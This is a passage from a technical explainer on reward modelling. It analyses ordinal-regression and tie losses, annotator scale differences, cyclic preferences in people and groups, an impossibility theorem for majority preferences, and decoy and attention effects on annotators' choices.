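| Loss | Slight preference, gap 0 | Strong preference, gap 0 | Slight preference, gap 3 | Strong preference, gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
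| Margin | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Soft label | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Ordinal | 0.44 | 0.95 | −0.74 | 0.50 |

The ordinal loss responds most when a pair is labelled "slightly better" but the model has scored the two responses far apart. Under the other losses, that label is mainly evidence that the chosen response is better, while under the ordinal loss it is also evidence that the gap is small.

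When the thresholds are learned, they and the scores can grow without limit. If every training pair falls in its correct band, doubling all the scores and thresholds always lowers the loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves this and adds a penalty on the squared thresholds, which also keeps the scores from growing. In the paper's runs without the penalty, the thresholds grew throughout training. With a light penalty, they moved in sudden jumps. Scores were unreliable during a jump, so the team did not select checkpoints from those periods.

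The paper also tests a second version, called the all-threshold loss. It checks whether the gap is on the correct side of each threshold and adds up the penalties for those where it isn't. A gap several bands away from the annotator's rating is on the wrong side of several thresholds, so the total penalty is larger.

Ordinal regression still assumes one score per response and the same thresholds for every annotator and prompt. It also fits opposed views badly. If half the annotators call A much better and half call it much worse, the best-fitting score gap is zero. At that gap, the model in the example predicts only 9% of ratings at either extreme.

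### Does ordinal regression work better?

*Beyond Binary Preferences* trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. Its best method used the probability formula above with symmetric thresholds, so the bands for "slightly better" and "slightly worse" were equally wide. These are the overall percentage scores on RM-Bench, another test of whether reward models rank responses correctly.

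| Dataset and model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordinal, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | 64.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 62.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 61.5 |

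The ordinal method has the best average, 63.8%, but the margin loss is only 1 point behind and does best in two of the six settings. On RewardBench, the ordinal method averages 1.8 points more than the runner-up, the scaled loss, and comes first in three of six settings. The paper's claim that its methods consistently match or exceed the alternatives overstates these results.

NVIDIA's finding that a scaled loss works better than a margin loss held up only partly. The scaled loss did better in five of the six settings on RewardBench, but in only two on RM-Bench.

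Each result comes from one training run, and another experiment in the paper suggests that chance alone could produce differences of this size. The team moved some of the training ratings one level up or down at random. Moving 75% of them lowered the RewardBench score from 84.3% to 80.8%, but moving all of them raised it to 84.6%. Corrupting more ratings should not improve the score, so variation between runs probably accounts for much of the 3.8-point difference between the 75% and 100% results.

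The paper calls this corruption "systematic" and concludes that the learned thresholds absorb such biases. But the ratings were shifted in random directions, whereas a systematic bias would move them the same way each time, as when an annotator always exaggerates. A shift of one level also never reverses a preference, since it can turn "slightly better" into a tie or into "better", but not into "slightly worse". The experiment therefore suggests that RewardBench accuracy depends on the direction of the labels and perhaps their rough strength, but hardly at all on the exact rating. Replacing ratings with entirely random ones did much more harm, lowering the score to 75.7% when half were random.

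Ordinal regression is designed to predict ratings, so testing it on that task is fairer. On 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact rating 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. (The paper's more prominent figure of about 85% within one level comes from HelpSteer3 validation data.) The team also froze the scores of models trained with the other losses and fitted thresholds afterwards. The best of these models came within one level 48.7% of the time.

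That comparison makes ordinal regression look better than it should. About 55% of HelpSteer2 pairs have a combined rating of zero or a slight preference, so always answering "about the same" would come within one level more often than any of the three comparison models. The team fitted these models' thresholds on pairs the models had already trained on, where repeated training had probably widened the score gaps. The margin model's thresholds came within one level on 77.8% of those training pairs. Fitting thresholds on pairs the models had not trained on would show whether ratings need to be part of training. Still, the ordinal model's 72.5% is well above 55%, so it learned something about preference strength.

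In the paper's other main result, a plain Bradley–Terry model trained on HelpSteer2 made 433 errors on RewardBench and the ordinal model made 282, a drop of 35%. The average error, measured by how much higher the model scored the wrong response, fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50.

Unlike the drop in the number of errors, the drop in their size depends on the scale of the scores. The penalty on the thresholds kept the ordinal model's scores within a few points of zero, while nothing similar limited the plain model's scores. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 8 would shrink its average error from 3.83 to 0.48 without changing any ranking. A gap of 3.83 corresponds to 98% confidence in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the plain model was badly overconfident when it was wrong, but a developer could correct general overconfidence by rescaling the scores. The paper would need to compare error sizes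 with the gaps on correctly ranked pairs to show that the ordinal model's mistakes are confined to close calls.

Training time may also have disadvantaged the plain model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports training all its models for eight passes through the data and keeping the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models trained on nearly the same data overfitted after one pass, with much higher validation loss and lower RewardBench scores.

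### Models that allow ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties long before anyone trained a language model. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper argued in 1967 that judges cannot perceive very small differences, so they declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(gap − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−gap − α)

A tie takes the remaining probability. This is ordinal regression with three ratings and thresholds at −α and α. The formula for a win is again the margin loss, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, so training with a fixed margin is the same as fitting the Rao–Kupper model to data with all the ties removed.

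Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, with a parameter ν that controls how common ties are. In terms of the positive strengths p_A and p_B,

P(A wins) = p_A / (p_A + p_B + 2ν√(p_A · p_B))

P(tie) = 2ν√(p_A · p_B) / (p_A + p_B + 2ν√(p_A · p_B))

Davidson's version keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins at p_A / p_B, as in the original model, but the Rao–Kupper version does not. If both models give equal responses a 50% chance of a tie, then at a gap of 2, Rao–Kupper predicts 71% wins for A, 25% ties and 4% wins for B, while Davidson predicts 53%, 39% and 7%.

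Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO and tested them on two translation tasks and one summarisation task. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They treated the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tie.

Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner, made results worse at almost every distance from the starting model. With either tie model, training on the same data gave about the same best quality in translation and summarisation as ordinary DPO on the clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to the starting model.

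Including ties in training also made the model much less confident about close pairs. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with ordinary DPO on only clear Chinese–English pairs, with β at 0.1, score gaps on unseen ties averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2. The model strongly favoured one translation in most ties, although the two were almost equally good by the automatic measure that had defined the training data. Training with ties under the Rao–Kupper model reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. Discarding near ties can therefore leave a model with large score gaps on them. Human annotators, however, might call different pairs equal.

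Ties also affect strength estimates when annotators must pick a winner. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) assumes that judgments follow the Rao–Kupper model and that people choose at random when they would rather declare a tie. These random choices bring the vote closer to even, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them underestimates the reward gap. If equal responses would tie half the time, the model estimates a true gap of 2 as about 1.6. The shortfall levels off at about 0.5 for large gaps, so it is largest as a proportion of the true gap when pairs are close.

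Liu and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a margin that depends on the score gap. They also report that training with explicit ties produces better policies, but language models labelled the ties because few human datasets include them.

### Estimating strength when nobody states it

Vote shares are the most direct substitute for ratings. If 14 of 20 annotators choose A, developers can use 0.7 as a soft label, which the Bradley–Terry model converts to a reward gap of about 0.85. They don't have to invent a way to turn verbal ratings into numbers. But most datasets have too few votes per comparison for this, and vote shares measure how many people prefer a response rather than how strongly they prefer it.

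Preference strength can also be estimated from a model's confidence, which is easier to collect than human ratings. The ensemble of ten reward models described earlier is one example, and other methods use the score gap from a single trained reward model as a margin or a weight. This can smooth out errors in individual labels, because the model has learned from many similar pairs. But a reward model trained only on winners has no separate information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Using its gaps as margins for another model can also pass on its mistakes and give extra weight to the ones it is most confident about.

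A third approach asks which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator sees that A beat B and that C beat D, possibly for a different prompt, and says which win was clearer. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, argue that people find this easier than placing a preference on a numerical scale. If A's win was clearer, the loss is

−log σ((r_A − r_B) − (r_C − r_D))

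The method uses the gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. It treats that margin as a constant when calculating the gradient, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by scoring D above C, which would reverse a preference it should learn. In the DPO version, the team also limited the margin to a fixed range and calculated it from a slowly updated copy of the policy, because training was unstable without these steps.

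Chittepu and colleagues first derived the comparisons from the AI ratings in UltraFeedback and used them to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs and win rate against ordinary DPO, with a reward model judging the latter.

| Training method | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Margin from the ratings | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Loss scaled by the ratings | 72.1% | 53.7% |
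| Comparisons of preferences, random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Comparisons of preferences, each preference used equally | 80.0% | 57.8% |

The random version did about as well as a margin taken directly from the ratings, although it used only information about which preferences were stronger. Their win rates differed by less than the reported uncertainty. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences, and the win rate was 62.2%, versus 56.9% for the margin from the ratings. That lead is larger than the uncertainty, but some of it may come from using a different AI judge. The team did not test the method with human annotators.

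Random pairing also reduces the influence of near ties. Only the stronger preference in each comparison changes the model, so a preference that is stronger than 10% of the others affects training in only about 10% of its comparisons. This may explain some of the method's success.

The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. Giving every preference an equal role raised accuracy by nearly 9 points, mostly on weak preferences, but produced a worse policy than random pairing. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to noisy weak preferences, but ordinary overfitting would not raise accuracy on held-out pairs. The model may instead have learned quirks of the AI ratings that recur across the dataset but have little to do with response quality.

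### When annotators use the scale differently

One annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". This is a serious objection to every method that uses stated strength, because these methods give more influence to people who exaggerate. Suppose two annotators have opposite but equally strong preferences about the same pair, and one calls A much better while the other calls B slightly better. The plain loss correctly gives a gap of zero. With the settings used above, soft labels put A ahead by 0.41, the margin loss by 1.00, the scaled loss by 1.10 and the ordinal loss by about 1.45. Ordinal regression does worst here because it treats the ratings most literally.

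Clear definitions can help. Wang and colleagues told annotators to choose "slightly better" only if the responses were equally accurate and followed instructions equally well, and "much better" if one response was correct and the other was not. These definitions tie the labels to observable differences, though annotators still had to judge what counted as a "major" difference in readability. They also change what strength means, since a mistake about a trivial fact can lead to a strong preference. The instructions also told annotators to choose the shorter response if the two were otherwise equal, so some slight preferences in the dataset may reflect that rule more than the annotators' own taste.

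Learned thresholds remove the need to decide in advance how large a reward difference "much better" represents, but a single set of thresholds describes an average annotator. A separate set for each annotator would account for those who consistently exaggerate, provided that everyone rated enough pairs.

Asking an annotator which of two preferences is stronger avoids the rating scale, so the answer doesn't depend on how they use its labels. An annotator who calls every preferred response "much better" can still say which preference is stronger. This works only if the same person judges both preferences, and it may be hard to decide whether the difference in quality between two poems is larger than the difference between two programs.

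An annotator who often says "much better" may be exaggerating or may really care more, and neither separate thresholds nor comparisons can distinguish the two. Adjusting for each annotator's habits treats everyone's preferences as equally intense on average, whereas taking the ratings at face value gives more weight to people with strong opinions or strong language. Collecting more ratings won't settle which approach is right, because the choice depends partly on whose preferences the reward model should represent.

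## Can people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A?

Every method in the last section gives each response one score, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. Human choices can break this rule in two ways. One person's choices may form a cycle, or the combined votes of several people may form one even though each person is consistent. Psychologists still disagree about whether individuals have cyclic preferences. Groups certainly can, but there is very little evidence on how often this happens with responses from language models.

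### Experiments on individuals

Kenneth May published an early test in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954). He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was the most intelligent, followed by Y and then Z. Y was the best looking, followed by Z and then X. Z was the richest, followed by X and then Y. X therefore beat Y in two of the three respects, Y beat Z in two, and Z beat X in two. Seventeen students preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and none chose the reverse cycle.

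Carelessness alone is a poor explanation. A student who tossed a coin for each pair would choose in a circle 25% of the time, close to the 27% that May found, but half of those circles should run the other way. The Bradley–Terry model also makes the two directions equally likely for any three scores, because the log-odds around a loop add up to zero. This holds even if every student has different scores. A 17–0 split would then happen about once in 65,000 experiments.

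May's result is therefore strong evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but weaker evidence that the students had cyclic preferences. Suppose a student really ranks X first, Y second and Z third, but chooses wrongly 2% of the time on the first two pairs and 40% of the time on X against Z. That student will make the same cyclic choices May found 38% of the time, and almost never the reverse cycle. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) describes a 1993 study that explained similar data by consistent preferences plus errors, though some of the error rates had to be above 25%.

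Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) reports the most influential experiment. Tversky used five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Participants saw the chances as sectors of a wheel, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Someone who ignored these small differences would always choose the larger prize in a neighbouring pair. But the chances in the first and last gambles differed noticeably, so the same person might prefer the last gamble to the first.

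From 18 volunteers, Tversky picked eight who had shown signs of this pattern in a preliminary session. Each chose from each of the 10 pairs of gambles 20 times, with other choices in between so that they would not remember their answers. Several chose in the predicted cycle more often than not. The cycle comes from a series of near ties, in which differences too small to matter individually add up to one that matters. An annotator's preferences might form a similar cycle across five responses if each had a little more detail and a few more small errors than the one before.

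### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Tversky's participants did not always make the same choice, so he counted a gamble as preferred to another if a person chose it in most repetitions. Consistency can then be defined in terms of probabilities. Suppose someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires the person to choose A over C at least half the time.
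- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as large as the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C).

The Bradley–Terry model implies both conditions and is stricter than either. Suppose the probability of preferring A to B is 0.73, B to C is 0.73 and A to C is 0.75. These satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but the Bradley–Terry model requires 0.88 for A over C. The earlier typo example violates strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle, because only about half of people prefer the corrected answer to the thorough one.

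### Consistent people whose choices look cyclic

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that violations of weak stochastic transitivity do not show that anyone has cyclic preferences. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking is consistent on any given day.

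They propose a different test. If a person always chooses according to some ranking, even one that changes from day to day, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This is because every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The adviser's choices give exactly 1, so she passes. Another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but fail this test, because they give a total of 1.1.

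Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations only about as often as the test's 5% false-alarm rate would produce by chance. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) later reached a similar conclusion about people with damage to part of the frontal lobe.

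Not everyone accepts the reanalysis. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's task and report that many participants broke weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. This does not contradict Regenwetter and colleagues, since the adviser also breaks weak stochastic transitivity. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out that Regenwetter and colleagues assume people draw a ranking at random for each choice. In his earlier experiments, he assumed that each person had fixed preferences and sometimes made mistakes. Those data also fitted consistent rankings, though with error rates above 20% for some pairs.

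The test can also miss real cycles. Someone who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but picks the wrong option a third of the time, will produce the same three frequencies as the adviser. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask each of them about all three pairs on the same day. The adviser's answers would never form a cycle, while the other person's often would.

The dispute matters less for reward modelling than it might seem. Regenwetter and colleagues make a good case that people are usually consistent at any given moment, but the Bradley–Terry model requires one set of scores to fit all their choices together. It cannot fit the adviser's combined choices, because no three scores can form a cycle. A reward model could predict them only if the prompt also included where she was teaching.

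### Why near ties produce false cycles

Cyclic preferences are hardest to establish among near ties, because votes between similar responses often form a cycle by chance. The table shows how often majority votes would do so if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, B lay midway between A and C, and different people judged each pair.

| People who prefer A to B, and B to C | People who prefer A to C | False cycles, 1 vote per pair | False cycles, 11 votes per pair |
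|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 55% | 60% | 24% | 20% |
| 73% | 88% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% | Almost none |

Extra votes quickly remove false cycles when the differences are clear, but they barely help when people split 55–45 and don't help at all when the responses are exactly equal. A real cycle among near ties is also hard to confirm. If each pair in a cycle splits 2 to 1, about 25 votes per pair give an 80% chance of detecting that the log-odds do not add up as the Bradley–Terry model requires, but if each pair splits 55–45, the same chance requires about 260 votes per pair.

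The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how inconsistent someone is. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a person who prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100, although only one choice breaks the pattern in either case. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticise the study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* for classifying its participants by an "index of intransitivity" that was not based on any model of how people choose.

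### Three consistent annotators, one cyclic majority

A group can produce a cycle even if nobody in it is ever inconsistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this in the eighteenth century, and it needs only three people:

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The annotators split 2 to 1 on each pair, and the majority preferences form a cycle.

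A Bradley–Terry model trained on these nine choices gives all three responses the same score. At the best fit, the number of wins that the model predicts for each response must equal the number it actually had. Each response won three of its six votes, which is what equal scores predict. The model therefore gives every choice a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or 0.693 per comparison. A model free to assign each pair its own probability would choose 2/3 and reach a loss of

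−(2/3) · log(2/3) − (1/3) · log(1/3) = 0.637

The difference in loss is small enough to overlook, but the second model would predict 67% of the choices correctly and the first only 50%.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives a general way to separate the linear part of the preferences, which scores can represent, from the cyclic part that they leave out. When the method is applied to log-odds, the linear part adds up to zero around any loop. In the three-annotator example, each step around the loop has log-odds of 0.693, so the preferences are entirely cyclic and the linear part is zero.

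Most preferences would be a mixture of a linear part and a cyclic part. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. There is no cycle, since most people prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. But the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so each of the three steps has a cyclic part of 0.5. Subtracting it leaves a linear part of 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1 for A over C.

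If each annotator ranks A, B and C consistently, the group's majority preferences can still form a cycle, but only a fairly weak one. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the cycle's three preferences, so the three majorities can't average more than two thirds, and at least one pair must be fairly close. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A, some of them must have circular preferences themselves.

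May's students, for example, preferred X to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29. These majorities average 69%, slightly more than a cycle can reach if each person's preferences are consistent. Without the 17 students who chose in a circle, the group's cycle disappears, because Y then beats X by 23 to 22 and both beat Z. Unlike Condorcet's cycle, this one therefore depended on individuals whose own preferences were circular.

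Combining votes into a single label can make a cycle look much stronger than it is. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) shows that cycles can be arbitrarily strong when a majority vote among consistent voters decides each comparison. If a population prefers A to B, B to C and C to A by 2 to 1 each, and 101 people vote on each pair, the majority vote will match the cycle more than 99.9% of the time. A dataset with only these majority labels would appear to show near-unanimous cyclic preferences.

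### The impossibility theorem

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no pair of responses is exactly tied, a reward function can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The function only has to give the higher score to whichever response in each pair most people prefer. This is a much weaker requirement than the Bradley–Terry model's, because the size of the gap between scores doesn't matter.

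One half of the proof is that a cycle rules out scores, because scores can't decrease at every step around the cycle and return to where they started. For the other half, if there are no cycles, the majority preferences put all the responses in a single order, and any list of numbers that decreases along that order will serve as scores. The paper also shows that in every longer cycle, three of the responses form a cycle themselves, so it is enough to check triples.

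The second part of the paper is about how often cycles occur. Suppose each annotator independently picks a ranking of n responses at random, with every ranking equally likely. With three annotators, any three responses form a cycle 1 time in 18. If the responses are divided into separate groups of three, the chance that at least one group forms a cycle is

1 − (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋

where ⌊n/3⌋ is the number of complete groups. This is 16% for nine responses, 44% for 30 and 99.7% for 300. The true chance of a cycle is higher, because the formula ignores cycles between groups. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that the chance approaches one exponentially fast for any fixed number of annotators from three upwards.

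They then extend the result to responses of unequal quality, using what they call the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then repeats the process with the remaining responses to rank them all. If all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the chance of a cycle still approaches one as the number of responses grows.

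### What happens when some responses are plainly better

The guarantee becomes very weak when responses differ clearly in quality. With three annotators, the paper's lower bound on the chance of a cycle is

1 − exp(−(A² / 6B²)³ · (n − 2) / 3)

where A and B are the lowest and highest weights allowed. If the best response can be nine times the weight of the worst, so that 90% of people prefer it, the bound does not reach 50% until there are about 240 million responses.

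The bound is very cautious, so it helps to calculate the chance for a single triple. For three annotators who follow the Luce model and responses with weights a, b and c, it is

12(abc)² / [(a + b + c)³ · (a + b)(b + c)(c + a)]

When all three responses are equally good, the chance of a cycle in this model is 5.6%, or 1 in 18. It is 5.2% if 55% of people prefer each response to the next, 1.1% if 73% do, and about 0.01% if 90% do. Cycles therefore occur mostly in near ties. A large set of responses will usually contain some cycle, but probably among responses that are almost equally good.

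The Luce model is also an odd basis for an argument against Bradley–Terry rewards. In a population that follows it, the share of people who prefer one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of both weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The population therefore has no cycles. Cycles appear only because the theorem takes the majority among a small, fixed number of annotators, who may not be representative. When all rankings are equally likely, for example, the population is evenly split on every pair, so any majority in a panel is due to chance. Liu, Long and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from a lemma in their proof.

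The theorem still matters for a developer who treats the majority of three annotators as the correct answer, because those labels will contain cycles that no score can reproduce. It provides little evidence about whether the wider public has cyclic preferences, which would require people to disagree in a structured way, as Condorcet's three voters do. The paper reports that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle, but real populations need not be spread evenly over those possibilities.

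An arithmetic question shows another problem with the assumptions. Under the Luce model with bounded weights, every wrong answer has at least a fixed minimum chance of ranking above the right one. With enough wrong answers, two of the three annotators will rank the same wrong answer above the right one. In reality, annotators who can do the sum will rank the right answer above every wrong one, however many there are.

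A cycle can also exclude the best response. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth is preferred to each of them 51% to 53% of the time. No set of scores can represent all of these preferences, but a reward model could still rank the fourth response first. Liu, Long and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern many responses and fully optimised training, whereas in practice annotators rank only a few responses and developers stop training earlier.

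### How often do cycles occur in practice?

Published rates of cycles in human comparisons of language-model responses are hard to find. Most preference datasets cannot be used to calculate a rate, because they contain either isolated pairs or individual rankings, which cannot contain cycles. Researchers could still look for cycles in the majority's preferences where several people ranked the same responses.

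The cyclic examples that researchers use to test reward models do not show how often annotators' choices form cycles. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a model that can represent cycles, using datasets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples. They built these examples from UltraFeedback's AI ratings by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, which shows that conflicting criteria can produce cycles.

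A language model's inconsistencies may have different causes from a person's, so evidence about AI systems needs to be kept separate from evidence about people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies cycles in language models' own forced choices. It explains them much as Regenwetter and colleagues explain the adviser's, as a mixture of several consistent rankings that looks incoherent only when the choices are combined. The paper offers evidence about what causes cycles in AI judgments but doesn't estimate how common they are in human ones.

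The figure in *Beyond Arrow* (2026) sounds much higher. The paper found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, and the options were whole language models. One model might beat another on two measures out of three, as May's marriage partners did. The paper counted a subject as cyclic if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models, so 51 out of 57 is not the chance that a given triple is cyclic.

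Measuring how often human preferences form cycles would require people to judge all three pairs in a triple separately, without seeing their earlier answers. Repeating the questions would help to distinguish cycles in one person's preferences from careless errors. Recording each annotator's choices would show whether a majority cycle came from people who were each consistent but disagreed with one another. At 25 votes per pair, 100 triples would take 7,500 judgments, enough to detect only cycles as strong as Condorcet's.

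## How does context change which response people prefer?

Cycles are one sign that people's choices don't follow fixed scores. Another is that people may prefer A to B in one setting and B to A in another. The reversal may come from the other options on the screen, the features that stand out when two responses appear together, the annotator's purpose, or a change of annotator. Near ties are the easiest to reverse. Lowering the log-odds of choosing A by 0.5 turns a 55% majority for A into a 43% minority, but only reduces a 90% majority to 85%.

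### Other options on the screen

Adding a poor option can make people more likely to choose one of the original options. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) studied this attraction effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. The added option, or decoy, is worse than one of the original options in every respect, but better than the other in at least one.

*The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes an example from Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky. When they offered one group a nice pen or $6, 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen, and a larger share of that group took the nice one. Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available, so adding the less attractive pen could not have raised the nice pen's share.

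In 1989, Simonson described the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when adding a more extreme one makes it the middle choice. For example, a reader who slightly prefers a short answer to a medium one may switch to the medium one when a very long answer is also shown.

Tversky and Simonson's 1993 model covers both effects. It adds a bonus to each option's ordinary value for how well it compares with the others on show. Option x's bonus against option y is

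R(x, y) = advantages of x / (advantages of x + disadvantages of x)

where large disadvantages count more than proportionally. The table gives an invented example. A short response scores 3 for brevity and 1 for thoroughness, a medium one 2 and 2, and a long one 1 and 3, so their ordinary values are equal. The decoy is as brief as the short response but scores 0 for thoroughness. Each disadvantage is squared.

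| Responses on show | Total bonus for each |
|---|---|
| Short, medium | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Short, medium, long | 0.83, 1.00, 0.83 |
| Short, long | 0.33, 0.33 |
| Short, long, decoy | 1.33, 0.76, 0.18 |

The medium response becomes the favourite when the long one is added because it has only small disadvantages compared with either the short or the long response. Adding the decoy makes people more likely to choose the short response because it is better than the decoy in at least one respect and worse in none.

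Both effects need at least three options, so they can't arise within a single pair, but they could have affected InstructGPT's contractors, who ranked several responses at once. Tversky and Simonson also argue that options people saw earlier change how they weigh the current ones, which can happen with only two responses. An annotator who has just judged several pairs in which a little more detail took 300 extra words may think the same detail is well worth 50. All these effects violate the Bradley–Terry assumption that nothing outside the pair affects the choice.

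It is unclear how strongly the attraction effect applies to written responses. Later consumer research found it mainly when numbers described the products, and usually not when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. Annotators' task is closer to tasting the drink, because they read the responses themselves rather than numerical descriptions of them.

AI judges can also be sensitive to extra options. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found an attraction effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose strength depended on the decoy's qualifications. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested a newer decision model, Jev, on BANKING77, a set of bank customers' queries. Adding an ordinary option changed Jev's top choice in 5–6% of items, and adding a near copy of an existing option changed it in 15%. On contested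 items, the rates were 14–16% and 31%. An added option took probability from the option it resembled, which is the reverse of the attraction effect.

Near copies would cause the same problem if annotators picked the best of three responses. Suppose people split evenly between A and B, and A′ is A with a comma moved. B would get half of the first choices, while A and A′ would get a quarter each. Luce's rule turns this into a score gap of 0.69 in B's favour, although A and B are tied. Full rankings avoid the problem, because people who prefer A would put both A and A′ above B.

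### What stands out within a pair

Even when an annotator compares only two responses, each affects what they notice about the other. In the theoretical paper *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), the option that is better on the attribute people attend to more wins a two-way comparison. An annotator can see headings and bullet points at a glance, but may need ten minutes of checking to find a false date. If the formatting already gives them a reason to choose, they may never check the date.

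Suppose response A is correct and plainly formatted, B is plainly formatted but contains an error, and C contains the same error but is well formatted. Of the annotators who notice the error, 90% choose the correct response. Those who miss it choose at random when the formatting is the same, and choose the better-formatted response 75% of the time when it differs. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that people look harder for errors when the responses don't otherwise differ.

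| Pair | Annotators who notice that only one response has the error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 75% | 80% choose A |
| C or B | None, since both have it | 75% choose C |
| A or C | 30% | 44.5% choose A |

Given the first two rows, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 57% will choose A over C. If annotators had noticed the error as often in the last pair as in the first, 74% would have chosen A. Being correct therefore helps A much more against a plain response than against a well-formatted one, so no single score for A fits both comparisons. Most people prefer C to A and A to B, so there is no cycle here, but the log-odds don't add as the model requires. Stronger effects could produce a cycle. Raheja and Pochhi attribute cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

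The evidence from real annotators is indirect. Zhang and colleagues listed length as a cause of disagreement much more often than they listed errors. That fits the idea that visible differences affect choices more than errors do, but errors may have been rarer. A better test would put the same factual error into pairs with and without a formatting difference, and measure how often people chose the correct response. The result also matters for training, because a policy can improve its formatting more easily than its accuracy.

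### Purposes that the prompt leaves out

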